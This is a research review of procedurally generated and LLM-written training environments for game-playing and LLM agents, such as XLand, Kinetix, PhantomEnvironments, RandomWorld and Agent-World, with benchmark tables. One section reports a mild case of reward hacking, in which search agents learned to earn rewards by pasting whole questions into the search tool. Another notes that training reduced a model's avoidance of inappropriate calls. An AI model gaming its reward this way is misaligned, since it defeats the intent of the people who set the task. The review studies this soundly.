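The Adaptive Agents Team also tested how these gains depended on model size and the number of training tasks. Among transformers (the type of network that LLMs use) with 6 million to 265 million parameters, larger ones scored higher, especially after several trials and on tasks where scores were low. However, the largest was not always the best choice for a given amount of computation. The team then compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The larger pool gave better results at both model sizes tested, and the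 larger model gained more from it. This suggests that a large enough model can overfit even to 200 million tasks.

Agents also did much better when they trained on tasks at the edge of their ability than when they trained on randomly selected tasks. Simple worlds, such as those with flat ground, limited how much a larger model could help. A developer who enlarges only the model, or only the pool of tasks, may therefore see less benefit than one who enlarges both and selects the tasks well. But the team tested task selection separately from pool size, and made most of these comparisons with a single training run for each setting.

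### Kinetix and other successors

DeepMind did not release XLand's code. Many researchers now use XLand-MiniGrid, an open version on a flat grid. Its tasks also have hidden goals and rules. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), XLand-MiniGrid can run thousands of environments at once on one graphics processor.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) has no hidden rules but covers a much wider range of physical problems. It generates tens of millions of 2D scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, and the agent controls every motor and thruster in the scene. One level may contain a walking robot, another a pinball machine and a third a spacecraft that has to land.

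After 5 billion steps of training on random levels, the agent attempted 74 handmade levels. It solved most of the small ones and some of the medium-sized ones, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Large random levels are more often impossible, so the agent has fewer useful ones to learn from. Prioritised level replay, a task-selection method that had helped AdA, did no better than random levels in early experiments, so Matthews and colleagues used a different filter.

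As in XLand, the benefits were clearer after further training. In Car-Ramp, a car has to drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time when it first encountered the level, and reliably after a little extra training. Matthews and colleagues stress that they saw this on only 2 of the 74 levels. General training sped up later learning on most of the large levels but slowed it on at least one.

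Transfer between Kinetix levels remains uneven. *Vintix II* (2026) took a transformer that adapts during use and tested it on six levels it had not trained on. On a scale where an expert scores 1, the model scored 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 on these levels, while it reached 1.0 on many of its training levels.

More varied training can help an agent transfer to new tasks but hinder it when it has to keep learning. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built Banyan, a grid world where an agent combines objects to make a target object, and varied the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe separately. More variety in any of the three reduced the drop in success when the agent moved to new examples of the same kind. In a related physics game, the drop was about 95 percentage points after training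 on one recipe and about 50 points after training on 1,000.

Seth and colleagues then moved the agent through ten sets of tasks in a row. A little variety helped it learn the later sets, but with a lot of variety, its success on new sets stopped improving, even though it kept getting better at old tasks it no longer practised. They found the same pattern in Kinetix. Most earlier studies tested agents only after training ended, so they would have missed this.

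### How far the skills reached

All of these agents learned to cope with the things their generator varied. Each generator also kept a good deal fixed.

| Generator | What changed between worlds | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| One Procgen game | Layout, graphics, position and timing of objects | Goal, controls, rules |
| XLand | Terrain, objects, goals, other players | Controls, physics, the set of relations used in goals |
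| XLand 2.0 (AdA) | All of these, and what objects turn into | Controls, physics, the form a rule can take |
| Kinetix | Shapes and joints, and so the machine the agent controls | 2D physics, the goal of touching green to blue |

The agents mostly failed when a task needed something that was rare or absent in training. The XLand agent fell into a chasm and got stuck, because no training world had contained a place without a way out. It also failed when it had to build several ramps. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation rarely arises in XLand. The limit isn't sharp, since the XLand agent did build a single ramp in a type of world it had never seen. Still, DeepMind claimed only that its agents were becoming "generally capable within this task space". By design, the Kinetix test used 74 handmade levels that the generator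 could in principle have produced.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent could move to a game built by someone else. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, said that earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded. His remark appears in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, an item about SIMA 2, an agent that uses an LLM.

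### What is different for LLMs

The number of levels that Procgen agents needed is a poor guide to how many environments an LLM needs, because a Procgen agent has to learn from pixels what a wall is, while an LLM has learned about calendars, permissions and error messages from text before agent training. The LLM may need fewer environments if training only has to make it use rules it learned from that text. Prior knowledge also complicates testing. An untrained game-playing network can do almost nothing, so any skill it shows later must come from training. An LLM might already have been able to handle the held-out environment, so researchers have to test it before training as well as after.

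LLM agents also act differently from game-playing agents. All 16 Procgen games share the same 15 actions, and XLand players always have the same controls. Li and colleagues contrast the predefined actions of traditional simulators with environments for LLMs, where the agent writes text and calls tools. A new calendar service may have tools the agent has never used, but they usually come with written descriptions. An LLM can learn some of the new rules by reading, whereas AdA received its rules in a fixed code or had to discover them. LLMs can still memorize the equivalent of a level, though, as Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models did when they began to ignore the move names in the prompt.

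Some researchers have applied AdA's repeated trials to LLMs. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model over several attempts at tasks such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, and tests it on others such as Mastermind and maze navigation. The test games have substantially different rules and strategies, so they differ more from the training games than new Procgen levels did from the levels used in training.

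The amount of practice is much harder to carry over to LLMs. Each XLand agent took about 50,000 steps per second, while an LLM has to generate text for every step and may then wait for a website or program to respond. *Agent-World* used only a few thousand RL samples for all its environments. With so few samples, an LLM practises far less in each environment than a game-playing agent did on its levels, so developers depend much more on what the model already knows.

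## Generating environments from rules

A program can generate text environments for LLM agents much as it generates CoinRun levels, as long as it can also compute the correct answer to every task. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) did this in *PhantomEnvironments* for search agents, which answer a question by querying a collection of documents and reading the results, often several times. People wrote the rules, and a program used them to generate the documents, questions and answers without a language model.

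### Building a fictional world

PhantomEnvironments builds on a generator that Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues presented in *PhantomWiki* (2025) for testing models. The generator first builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child, then makes random pairs of people friends. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies. The training world has 1,000 people in 100 families.

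Next, the program fills in templates to write a short article about each person, with sentences such as "The occupation of Stacia Toombs is actuary." Gong and colleagues also tried having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the articles, but it made factual errors, so they kept the templates.

The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into text. A simplified version has three rules:

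- S → Who is R?
- R → the *relation* of R′
- R′ → R, or a *name*

Using the second rule three times gives "Who is the *relation* of the *relation* of the *relation* of *name*?" With a name from one of Gong and colleagues' example worlds, this could become "Who is the friend of the husband of the sister of Stacia Toombs?" This is a three-hop question because the answer is three links away from Stacia.

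While it builds the question, the program also builds a matching query in Prolog, a programming language that finds every value consistent with a set of facts and rules:

`?- friend(X2, Y), husband(X1, X2), sister("Stacia Toombs", X1).`

Prolog finds that Stacia's sister (X1) is Shelli Beltran, Shelli's husband (X2) is Dino Beltran, and Dino's friend (Y) is Alvaro Smock. The friendship is odd because Alvaro is Stacia's great-grandfather and more than 60 years older than Dino, but the program ignores age when it assigns friends. The answer is still correct because the database defines what is true in this world.

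The agent sees only the question. It can't query the database, but it has a search tool that returns the three best-matching articles. It might look up Stacia to find Shelli, then Shelli to find Dino, then Dino to find Alvaro. Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per question and up to ten turns per attempt, and rewards only the final answer.

Some questions have several correct answers, so the reward is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct answers that it found):

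F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Shelli has three children. An agent that names two of them and nobody else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it earns 0.8. Kabra and colleagues removed questions that begin with "How many" because an agent can too easily earn rewards on them without searching.

They generated about 55,000 training questions with chains of up to seven links. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, this is one environment with 55,000 tasks, and a second fictional world would only add tasks. The experiments therefore test whether practice in a generated environment transfers to real questions, but provide little evidence about whether adding rule sets helps.

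### From fictional people to real questions

Kabra and colleagues trained four small models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Phi-4-mini. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, and each run used every question once. They tested the agents on six benchmarks. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue draw on Wikipedia from 2018. FRAMES uses articles from June 2023, and the two versions of SynthWorlds use facts from January 2025, one with real names and one with fictional names.

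The average F1 score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 25.5 to 48.4 out of 100. All four models improved on all six benchmarks. The Llama model improved most, from 9.5 to 35.1, though it started so low that part of the gain may come from learning to use the search tool and present an answer.

An earlier study, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect of this kind. It put all the documents in the prompt, so the models did not have to search. As a control, it rewarded models only for putting an answer between the right markers, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's HotpotQA score from 2 to 43. The same reward did little for newer Qwen3 models, which already used the markers. Those models still improved when they trained on generated questions.

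Memorising the fictional people does not explain the gains either, because the search agents did as well in a new world of 1,000 people as in the training world, at every chain length, and only slightly worse in a world of 10,000. Both Qwen models also learned to search more on longer chains, with the number of searches rising roughly linearly with chain length. Llama's searches levelled off on longer chains, and Phi did not adjust its searching to chain length.

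In another test, the agents searched a single pool containing the documents of all six benchmarks, many of them near-duplicates. The trained 7-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points on average and the trained Llama model lost about 5, so the Llama model's searching was easier to disrupt.

### Fictional and real training data compared

To test whether real questions teach the same skill much better, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 55,000 real questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. The table gives F1 scores for the two Qwen models, with one training run per kind of data.

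| Benchmark | 3B, untrained | 3B, fictional data | 3B, real data | 7B, untrained | 7B, fictional data | 7B, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, fictional names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
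| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on real data gives higher scores than training on fictional data on the three older benchmarks. Over both training runs, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 with real data and 52.2 with fictional data. This is expected, because the real training questions draw on the same 2018 Wikipedia facts as the tests, and some come from HotpotQA itself.

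On the three newer benchmarks together, both Qwen models score higher after training on fictional data than on real data. But much of this lead comes from the version of SynthWorlds with fictional names. On the version with real names, the models score slightly higher after training on real data, by margins that could be due to chance. Without the fictional version, the 7-billion-parameter model averages about the same on the newer benchmarks after either kind of training (37.6 with fictional data and 37.0 with real data). Llama and Phi score higher with real data on the newer benchmarks too, although training broke down in a couple of these runs and the researchers had to use earlier checkpoints.

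Across all six benchmarks, the two kinds of data perform about equally well for the smaller Qwen model, and real data lead by about 2 points for the larger one. This weakens the claim that fictional data are better for newer material. Even so, questions about invented people worked nearly as well as human-written questions about real facts.

### The knowledge advantage gap

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate what a model can work out from what it remembers. It takes connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renames everything consistently. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents about the renamed world, and the researchers then restored the real names to make a matching set. The questions need the same steps in both versions, but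 a model can't use remembered facts about Toronto to answer questions about Metrovale.

The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between the two scores:

KA = P(real names) − P(fictional names)

The untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a gap of 8 percentage points. Kabra and colleagues found that training on real data widened it to 11, while training on fictional data reduced it to 0. They argue that an agent trained on real questions can sometimes skip a search because it remembers the fact, but an agent trained in a fictional world has to look everything up.

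The gap between the agent's SynthWorlds scores with real and fictional names closed because the agent became much better with fictional names, not because it forgot what it knew. Its scores on separate tests of factual recall and general knowledge barely changed, and its SynthWorlds score with real names was close to that of the agent trained on real data. Some of the improvement with fictional names may reflect practice with the many unfamiliar names in its training.

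The effect also varies between models. The gap disappeared for both Qwen models, but it only shrank from about 5 points to 4 for Llama, and it grew from 7 to 8 for Phi.

### Which kinds of question helped

Because a program writes the questions, researchers can change one feature of them and keep the articles the same. Kabra and colleagues compared three sets of training questions, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models:

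- plain chains of up to seven links;
- a mixture in which half the questions compare two chains, for example by asking who is older, the friend of Alice's parent or Bob's sister;
- a mixture in which half the questions add two or three constraints to a chain, for example that the friend's hobby must be reading.

Plain chains transferred at least as well overall as either mixture. Adding comparison questions to the training set improved results on the comparison questions in two real-world benchmarks, especially for Llama, which had been weak at them, but didn't help elsewhere. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the number of links matters most for transfer. However, all three sets had chains of up to seven links, so the comparison shows that other additions helped less, but not how much worse an agent would do after training only on short chains.

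The constraints did harm because a rare job or an exact date of birth identifies a person so well that an agent could paste the whole question into the search tool and often get the right article at once. The agent then earned the reward without learning to split the question into steps. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the task's author did not intend. The verifier was exact and every rewarded answer was correct, but training on these questions still reinforced the shortcut.

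The habit carried over to real questions. One question in MuSiQue asks what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained with constraints searched for the whole question, then for five near-copies of it, and wrongly answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", which is Julian Lennon's own song. The agent trained on plain chains first asked who performed "Valotte". It found that Julian Lennon did, then asked which song McCartney wrote for him and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

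### RandomWorld and generated tools

*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, which generates tools as well as tasks. RandomWorld is built on 73 hand-written data types, such as month names, film titles and prices. Each type has a small program that produces random examples and another that checks whether a value belongs to the type.

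To make a tool, RandomWorld picks the types of its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a matching name and description and rates how realistic the tool is. About 89% of the candidates scored too low and were discarded. When an agent calls a tool, the program returns a random value of the output type and stores it so that the same call always returns the same result. Calling a tool with the wrong type of input returns an error.

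A task is a chain of tool calls whose input and output types match. For example, one tool might take a position in a shopping cart and return a product, a second might return a product's lowest price, and a third might add two prices. The program can link these into a task that asks for the combined price of two items in the cart. It removes any call that doesn't contribute to the final value and adds others until the chain has the required length. GPT-4o writes the request without seeing the values the tools return, then tries to solve it. The program keeps only the tasks that GPT-4o solves. This check ensures the request contains enough information, but it can remove valid tasks that are too hard for GPT-4o.

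Sullivan and colleagues made 12,000 tasks with 556 tools, six of them hand-written, for about $150 in GPT-4o fees. They trained two versions each of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one with SFT and one with GRPO. The first row of the table shows results on RandomWorld tasks with 75 tools that were not in the training set. The remaining rows show results on two benchmarks by other researchers. All figures are percentages of tasks with the right final answer.

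| Test | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, GRPO | Llama, untrained | Llama, SFT | Llama, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomWorld, new tools | 10.9 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 85.5 | 72.1 |
| ToolQA, easy questions | 25.8 | 30.7 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 8.6 | 25.1 |
| ToolQA, hard questions | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| NESTFUL | 28 | 32 | 30 | 16 | 4 | 10 |

The models learned to use new RandomWorld tools very well, but this skill transferred weakly to the outside benchmarks. Qwen improved a little on most of them. Llama got worse on NESTFUL with either method, and SFT cut its score on the easy ToolQA questions by almost two-thirds. Good results with new tools from the same generator therefore predict poorly how an agent will do with tools that someone else built.

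Sullivan and colleagues also varied the number of tools and the number of tasks separately, which few studies do. When they trained Qwen with GRPO on a quarter of the tools but the same number of tasks, its score on new RandomWorld tools hardly changed, from 53.6% to 52.9%. With all the tools but only a quarter of the tasks, the score fell to 34.8%. This drop is hard to interpret because each model went through its tasks once, so the model with fewer tasks also got less training. Neither cut made much difference on the outside benchmarks.

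The result for tools is more surprising if one expects variety to help. This may be because the tools differ less than their names suggest. Nearly all of them accept values of some type and return a random value of another, and apart from logging in to an app, calls do not change what later calls can do. An agent that has learned to read descriptions and match types may gain little from 400 more such tools. In a calendar, by contrast, granting a permission changes what another person can do next.

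### Reasoning Gym and generated puzzles

Puzzles are simpler to generate because the model only has to reply once. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software library with more than 100 puzzle generators for algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. As in RLVE, each generator comes with a program that checks answers. Developers can adjust the difficulty, structure and presentation of the puzzles, for example by changing the number of nodes in a graph or the names of the variables in an equation.

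Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one subject at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its score in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised its algebra score to 46%, although the model remained poor at games. But scores on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, fell by about 2 points after training on either algebra or games.

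The gains on established mathematics tests were less even. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, the Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but a Llama model of similar size rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained half a point, which is less than the margin of error. Since format training alone can raise a Qwen2.5 model's scores so much, some of Qwen's gains may also come from learning how to present answers.

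Training on generated puzzles can also help models answer real-world questions. Kabra, Yin and colleagues trained models on two Reasoning Gym generators, one about family relationships and one about telling liars from truth-tellers, and the models improved on real questions when the prompt contained the documents. Arithmetic word problems from another generator helped too. RL on these raised a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model from 36 to 48 on HotpotQA, while SFT on worked solutions raised it to 40. A larger Qwen3 model gained 7 points from RL and lost 2 from SFT. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test still worked better than training on any of the generated ones.

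Later projects have extended the approach. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators and produces images along with its puzzles. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated tasks mainly for supervised training.

### Costs and limits

Generating text from rules takes very little computation. Gong and colleagues made a world of 1,000 people in about 3 seconds and one of 100,000 people in under 6 minutes, using ordinary processors. Training takes far more computation. Each PhantomEnvironments run took up to two days on two Nvidia B200 chips, and training on real questions would have needed the same computation. Using rules saves the developer the work of writing questions and checking answers. A developer can also generate a new world for every test, so an agent can't have seen the answers before.

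The most obvious weakness of these environments is their language. Gu and colleagues criticise template sentences like PhantomWiki's as too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings. This simplicity seems to matter less for training, probably because the models could already read ordinary English and mainly had to learn when to search again. That may not hold for tasks where much of the difficulty is in the wording, such as reading a long email thread in which two people gradually agree on a date.

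The experiments also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models are more likely to break a question into steps without special training, so they might gain less from training on chains of fictional relatives. A search agent also only reads, so its training does not cover mistakes that change the environment, such as deleting a meeting or giving the wrong person access.

Rules could also generate some tasks other than search. A program could fill a calendar with staff, meetings and permissions, generate the question "Who can edit Bob's project calendar?", and compute the answer. A request to move a meeting without annoying an important client would be harder to handle this way, because it has no exact answer to compute. Stojanovski and colleagues also expect rule-based generation to be difficult for tasks whose answers have no fixed structure, or that need creativity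 or a lot of specialist knowledge.

Someone also has to write the rules. PhantomWiki needed a grammar, article templates and Prolog rules for a world that contains only people and their relationships. A developer who wants hundreds of services, each with its own permissions and side effects, would have to write hundreds of such programs or find a way to produce them with less work.

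## Having language models write environments as code

A language model can write an environment as code. Given a theme such as an office calendar, it writes the database, tools, tasks and verifiers before training starts, and these run as ordinary code during training. When an agent calls a tool, a program reads or changes the stored records, so the same call in the same state gives the same result and takes almost no compute. Li and colleagues call this symbolic synthesis, as opposed to neural synthesis, in which a neural network produces the environment's responses.

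The main risk is errors in code that nobody has read. For example, a model may write a tool that wrongly lets anyone who can view a calendar also share it, then repeat the error in the verifier, which accepts the result. Much of the work therefore goes into catching such mistakes.

### How *Agent-World* builds an environment

*Agent-World* takes its themes from real material: tool documentation from open datasets, documents in which companies specify software they want built, and published descriptions of servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

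For each theme, a research agent searches the web for relevant data and stores it in files that serve as the database. One pass usually gives a small, simple database, so the agent repeats the search several times to expand it. The agent collects web data rather than inventing it because the web holds plenty of structured information that reflects how real services work.

A coding agent then writes Python tools that read and change the database, along with several tests for each tool. A tool stays if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. This is a low bar, although a failed test may mean that the test itself is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, does both the research and the programming. The process started with a little over 2,000 environments and kept 1,978 of them, with 19,822 tools.

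### Making tasks with known answers

*Agent-World* makes tasks in two ways. One starts from a graph in which each point is a tool and a language model rates the links between them. A link has weight 3 if one tool needs the other's output. For example, adding a guest to an event requires the identifier returned by `events_insert`. The weight is 2 if the output is useful but available elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. A program then picks a sequence of tools by walking through the graph at random, favouring heavier links.

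The walk gives a sequence of tools, and the program fills in their arguments. A language model then removes unnecessary steps and drafts a request that the sequence would satisfy. The program runs the sequence and records the result as the reference answer. Finally, the model rewrites the request to fit the actual data, without naming any tools.

A simple sequence can't express a request such as "move every meeting with more than six guests to a larger room, unless the organiser is away". For tasks like this, the model writes the request and then a Python program that solves it with loops and conditions. The program's output becomes the reference answer, and the model writes another program to check an agent's answer or the final state of the database.

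As a last check, an agent attempts each task five times, and the task stays only if at least two runs succeed consistently. This removes impossible and badly worded tasks, but also many hard ones. A task the agent solves 20% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing, and one it solves 10% of the time has about an 8% chance. Two runs can also make the same mistake, so a consistent answer is not necessarily right.

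To make tasks harder, the program takes longer walks with fewer obvious links, and the model makes the requests less explicit. The finished tasks take more than 20 turns on average. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong ByteDance model, solved most of them only once in ten attempts. This is surprising because the tasks had passed a check that required another agent to solve them twice in five attempts. Perhaps the researchers raised the difficulty after the check, or the check was more lenient than the final scoring.

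Language models also grade some of the tasks during training. Code checks the tasks that came with Python solutions. For tasks from the graph, a language model judges the agent's answer against a list of criteria and gives a reward only if the answer meets all of them.

### Testing, diagnosis and new tasks

*Agent-World* also uses its environments to find the agent's weaknesses. It sorts them into 20 categories and picks five from each for testing. In each round, the pipeline writes new tasks for these environments and the agent attempts them. A diagnosis agent then reads the failure records, ranks the environments where the agent does worst, and writes guidelines for tasks that would exercise the missing skills. The pipeline generates those tasks, sometimes with a larger database, and RL continues on them.

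The researchers ran two rounds on their own 14-billion-parameter agent and on an 8-billion-parameter agent from another project, EnvScaler. The table shows percentages on three tool-use benchmarks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, BFCL tests whether models call functions correctly, and MCP-Mark uses real tool servers, here for the Postgres database.

| Benchmark | *Agent-World* 14B, start | One round | Two rounds | EnvScaler 8B, start | One round | Two rounds |
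|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| BFCL V4 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| MCP-Mark, Postgres | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 |

The τ²-Bench scores for the 14-billion-parameter agent are uncertain. The paper's table shows a rise from 60.2% to 65.4%, while its text gives a rise from 45.3% to 50.5%, which is the same gain of 5.2 points. The main results also list 65.4% as the overall score, but the retail, telecom and airline scores beside it average 60.9%. For most other models, the overall score is the average of those three.

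The loop improved both agents on all three benchmarks, though by less in the second round. Each round also gave the agent more RL training, so a comparison with the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen new tasks would show how much the diagnosis contributed.

### Four other designs

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) starts from requests in existing tool-use datasets. A model infers what kind of service each request would need, then plans and writes it. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) starts from the names of only 100 popular websites, which a model expands into 1,000 scenarios. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong et al., 2026) turns programming exercises into environments. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2025) generates small game-like worlds, mainly for testing.

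| System | Number of environments | Check before use | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | 191 | At least 85% of 100 trial calls must behave as expected | State held in a Python program, no delays or network faults |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | Each piece of code must run, with up to five repairs | SQL database, MCP tools, user already logged in |
| CodeGym | 13,116 | One of ten model-written programs must solve the task with the tools alone | One answer submitted at the end, reward of 0 or 1 |
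| AutoEnv | 36 | Code runs, levels are valid, and a weaker model doesn't consistently beat a stronger one | Turn-based worlds described in text, about six actions each |

EnvScaler and Agent World Model build similar services in opposite orders. EnvScaler generates the service first, then fills its database and asks a model for a hard task that the data make possible. Agent World Model starts with ten tasks per scenario and treats them as requirements, so a language model creates only the tables and tools those tasks need. This should make the tasks more likely to work, but an agent that tries an unexpected approach may need a tool that doesn't exist.

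Their checks also differ. In EnvScaler, one model makes trial calls without seeing the code, including deliberately bad ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the code, the result and the change in state, and decides whether the tool worked correctly. This process rejected 75 of 266 environments. Wang and colleagues mostly check that the code runs, which won't catch a tool that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

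Even so, Wang and colleagues found that tasks in their Agent World Model worked more often than those in EnvScaler. They had two language models inspect 100 environments from each project. The models estimated that bugs blocked 12% to 14% of Agent World Model's tasks and 47% to 57% of EnvScaler's. Most environments in both projects contained at least one bug. In Song and colleagues' own inspection, however, EnvScaler's environments averaged more than 8.5 on tool correctness and robustness. Some of the difference may arise because a tool can work as described and still not be enough for a particular task. Each team was also evaluating its own work.

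CodeGym's answers have a firmer basis, because every exercise comes with a solution. One exercise asks for the number closest to a target in a sorted list. In the environment, the agent can't see the list. It can ask for the list's length and the target, look up one position at a time, and submit an answer. For the list 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target 8, it might look up the third, first and second positions and submit 9. The original solution computes the correct answer for every test case.

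Du and colleagues then keep only tasks that need between 10 and 256 calls, that have at least four different tools, and that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fails in at least three of four attempts. Training that model on the filtered tasks raised its average on outside benchmarks from 42.3 to 49.6, compared with 46.2 for training on all tasks.

AutoEnv separates an environment's rules, what the agent can observe, and how the observations are worded, so a developer can change one and keep the others. Some of its worlds use misleading words, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Reversing the wording of ordinary worlds without changing the rules lowered performance by 68.8%, so the models evidently relied heavily on what the words usually mean.

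This creates a problem for AutoEnv's final check, which discards a world if GPT-4o-mini consistently outscores DeepSeek-V3.1 in it. The check is meant to remove worlds where rewards are close to random, but it could also remove a valid world in which the stronger model's expectations mislead it.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues used AutoEnv to test ways of improving an agent by rewriting its prompt or its surrounding code. The best single method gained 8 points on 6 selected environments but only 3 on all 36. The researchers conclude that no fixed method suits very different environments. However, the two tests used different models, so the number of environments may not explain the whole difference.

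### Copies of websites for computer use

Some agents use a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Training them on live websites is difficult because many useful tasks require a login or can't be undone. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft built six working copies of such services, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace.

People first recorded themselves using the original site. A coding agent then wrote a copy with a web interface, a server, a database and realistic data. The first version typically had dead buttons and inconsistent behaviour, which took three to five rounds of human review to fix. To check a task, a program lists every database row that changed, and a language model decides whether these are exactly the changes the task required. This check is stricter than the Calendar Gym's query, which ignores side effects.

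GPT-5.4 solved tasks on these sites and on live ones, and Fara-1.5 learned through SFT to imitate GPT-5.4's successful attempts. On new tasks from the same six sites, the 9-billion-parameter version succeeded 71.8% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's 79.4%. Its predecessor, Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, scored 18.8%. These results show that a small model can learn the sites. They don't show how much training on the copies contributed, because the two Fara models also differ in their base model and other training data.

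In a separate experiment, Awadallah and colleagues tested whether skills learned on copies of websites work on the real sites. They copied Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, trained a Qwen model on the copies, and tested it on the live versions. They trained a control model only on a small amount of data from other sites.

| Live site | Control (% success) | With training on copies |
|---|---|---|
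| Allrecipes | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Apple | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5 | 73.0 |
| GitHub | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| All four | 73.4 | 83.4 |

Training on the copies helped on every site, even though the live versions had advertisements, delays and different layouts. The model trained on the copies also had more training overall, so some of the gain may come from extra practice in using websites. The test used the same sites that had been copied, so the experiment gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

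### Do agents learn the quirks of a synthetic suite?

Services from one generator may share features that real services lack, and agents may learn habits that work only in the generated services. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their environments have no delays or network problems, and that business rules written by a model may differ from real ones. Wang and colleagues assume that the user has already logged in and leave out access control, so an agent trained on their version of a calendar would learn little about sharing permissions.

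Such gaps affect what agents learn. Agent World Model has no tasks that an agent should decline, and its reward for correctly formatted calls discourages refusals. After training on it, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCL that tests whether a model avoids inappropriate calls. Song and colleagues found a similar effect with APIGen-MT, a dataset of conversations from the same two services as τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Training on it raised a small model's τ-Bench score from 20.2% to 33.9% but lowered its BFCL score on multi-turn tasks from 6.9% to 3.0%. The model had learned to talk to the user before using any tools, which doesn't suit BFCL.

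A benchmark's interface can also exaggerate the gains. Wang and colleagues changed their benchmarks so that the agent accesses every tool through two general ones, one that lists the tools and one that calls them. With this interface, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.6% to 80.4% on a set of mostly single-turn BFCL requests. In *Agent-World*'s evaluation, the original and trained models both scored 90.2% on what appears to be the same kind of request, so most of that 21-point gain seems to come from learning the interface. The improvement on τ²-Bench looks more reliable, at 7 points in Wang and colleagues' tests and 8 in *Agent-World*'s.

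Other results suggest that agents learn more than the quirks of their training environments. Song and colleagues split their environments into two halves by how closely the topics and tools resembled those in BFCL. Training on either half gave nearly the same BFCL score, clearly better than no training. Similar subject matter therefore can't explain the gains, although all the environments were built on the same kind of Python program.

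CodeGym provides stronger evidence because its exercises have little in common with the benchmarks. Training on them raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 41.4% to 54.4% on τ-Bench's retail tasks and from 66.8% to 80.8% on 50 problems from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The trained model planned further ahead before acting. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained less on average and often repeated a failed call with the same arguments.

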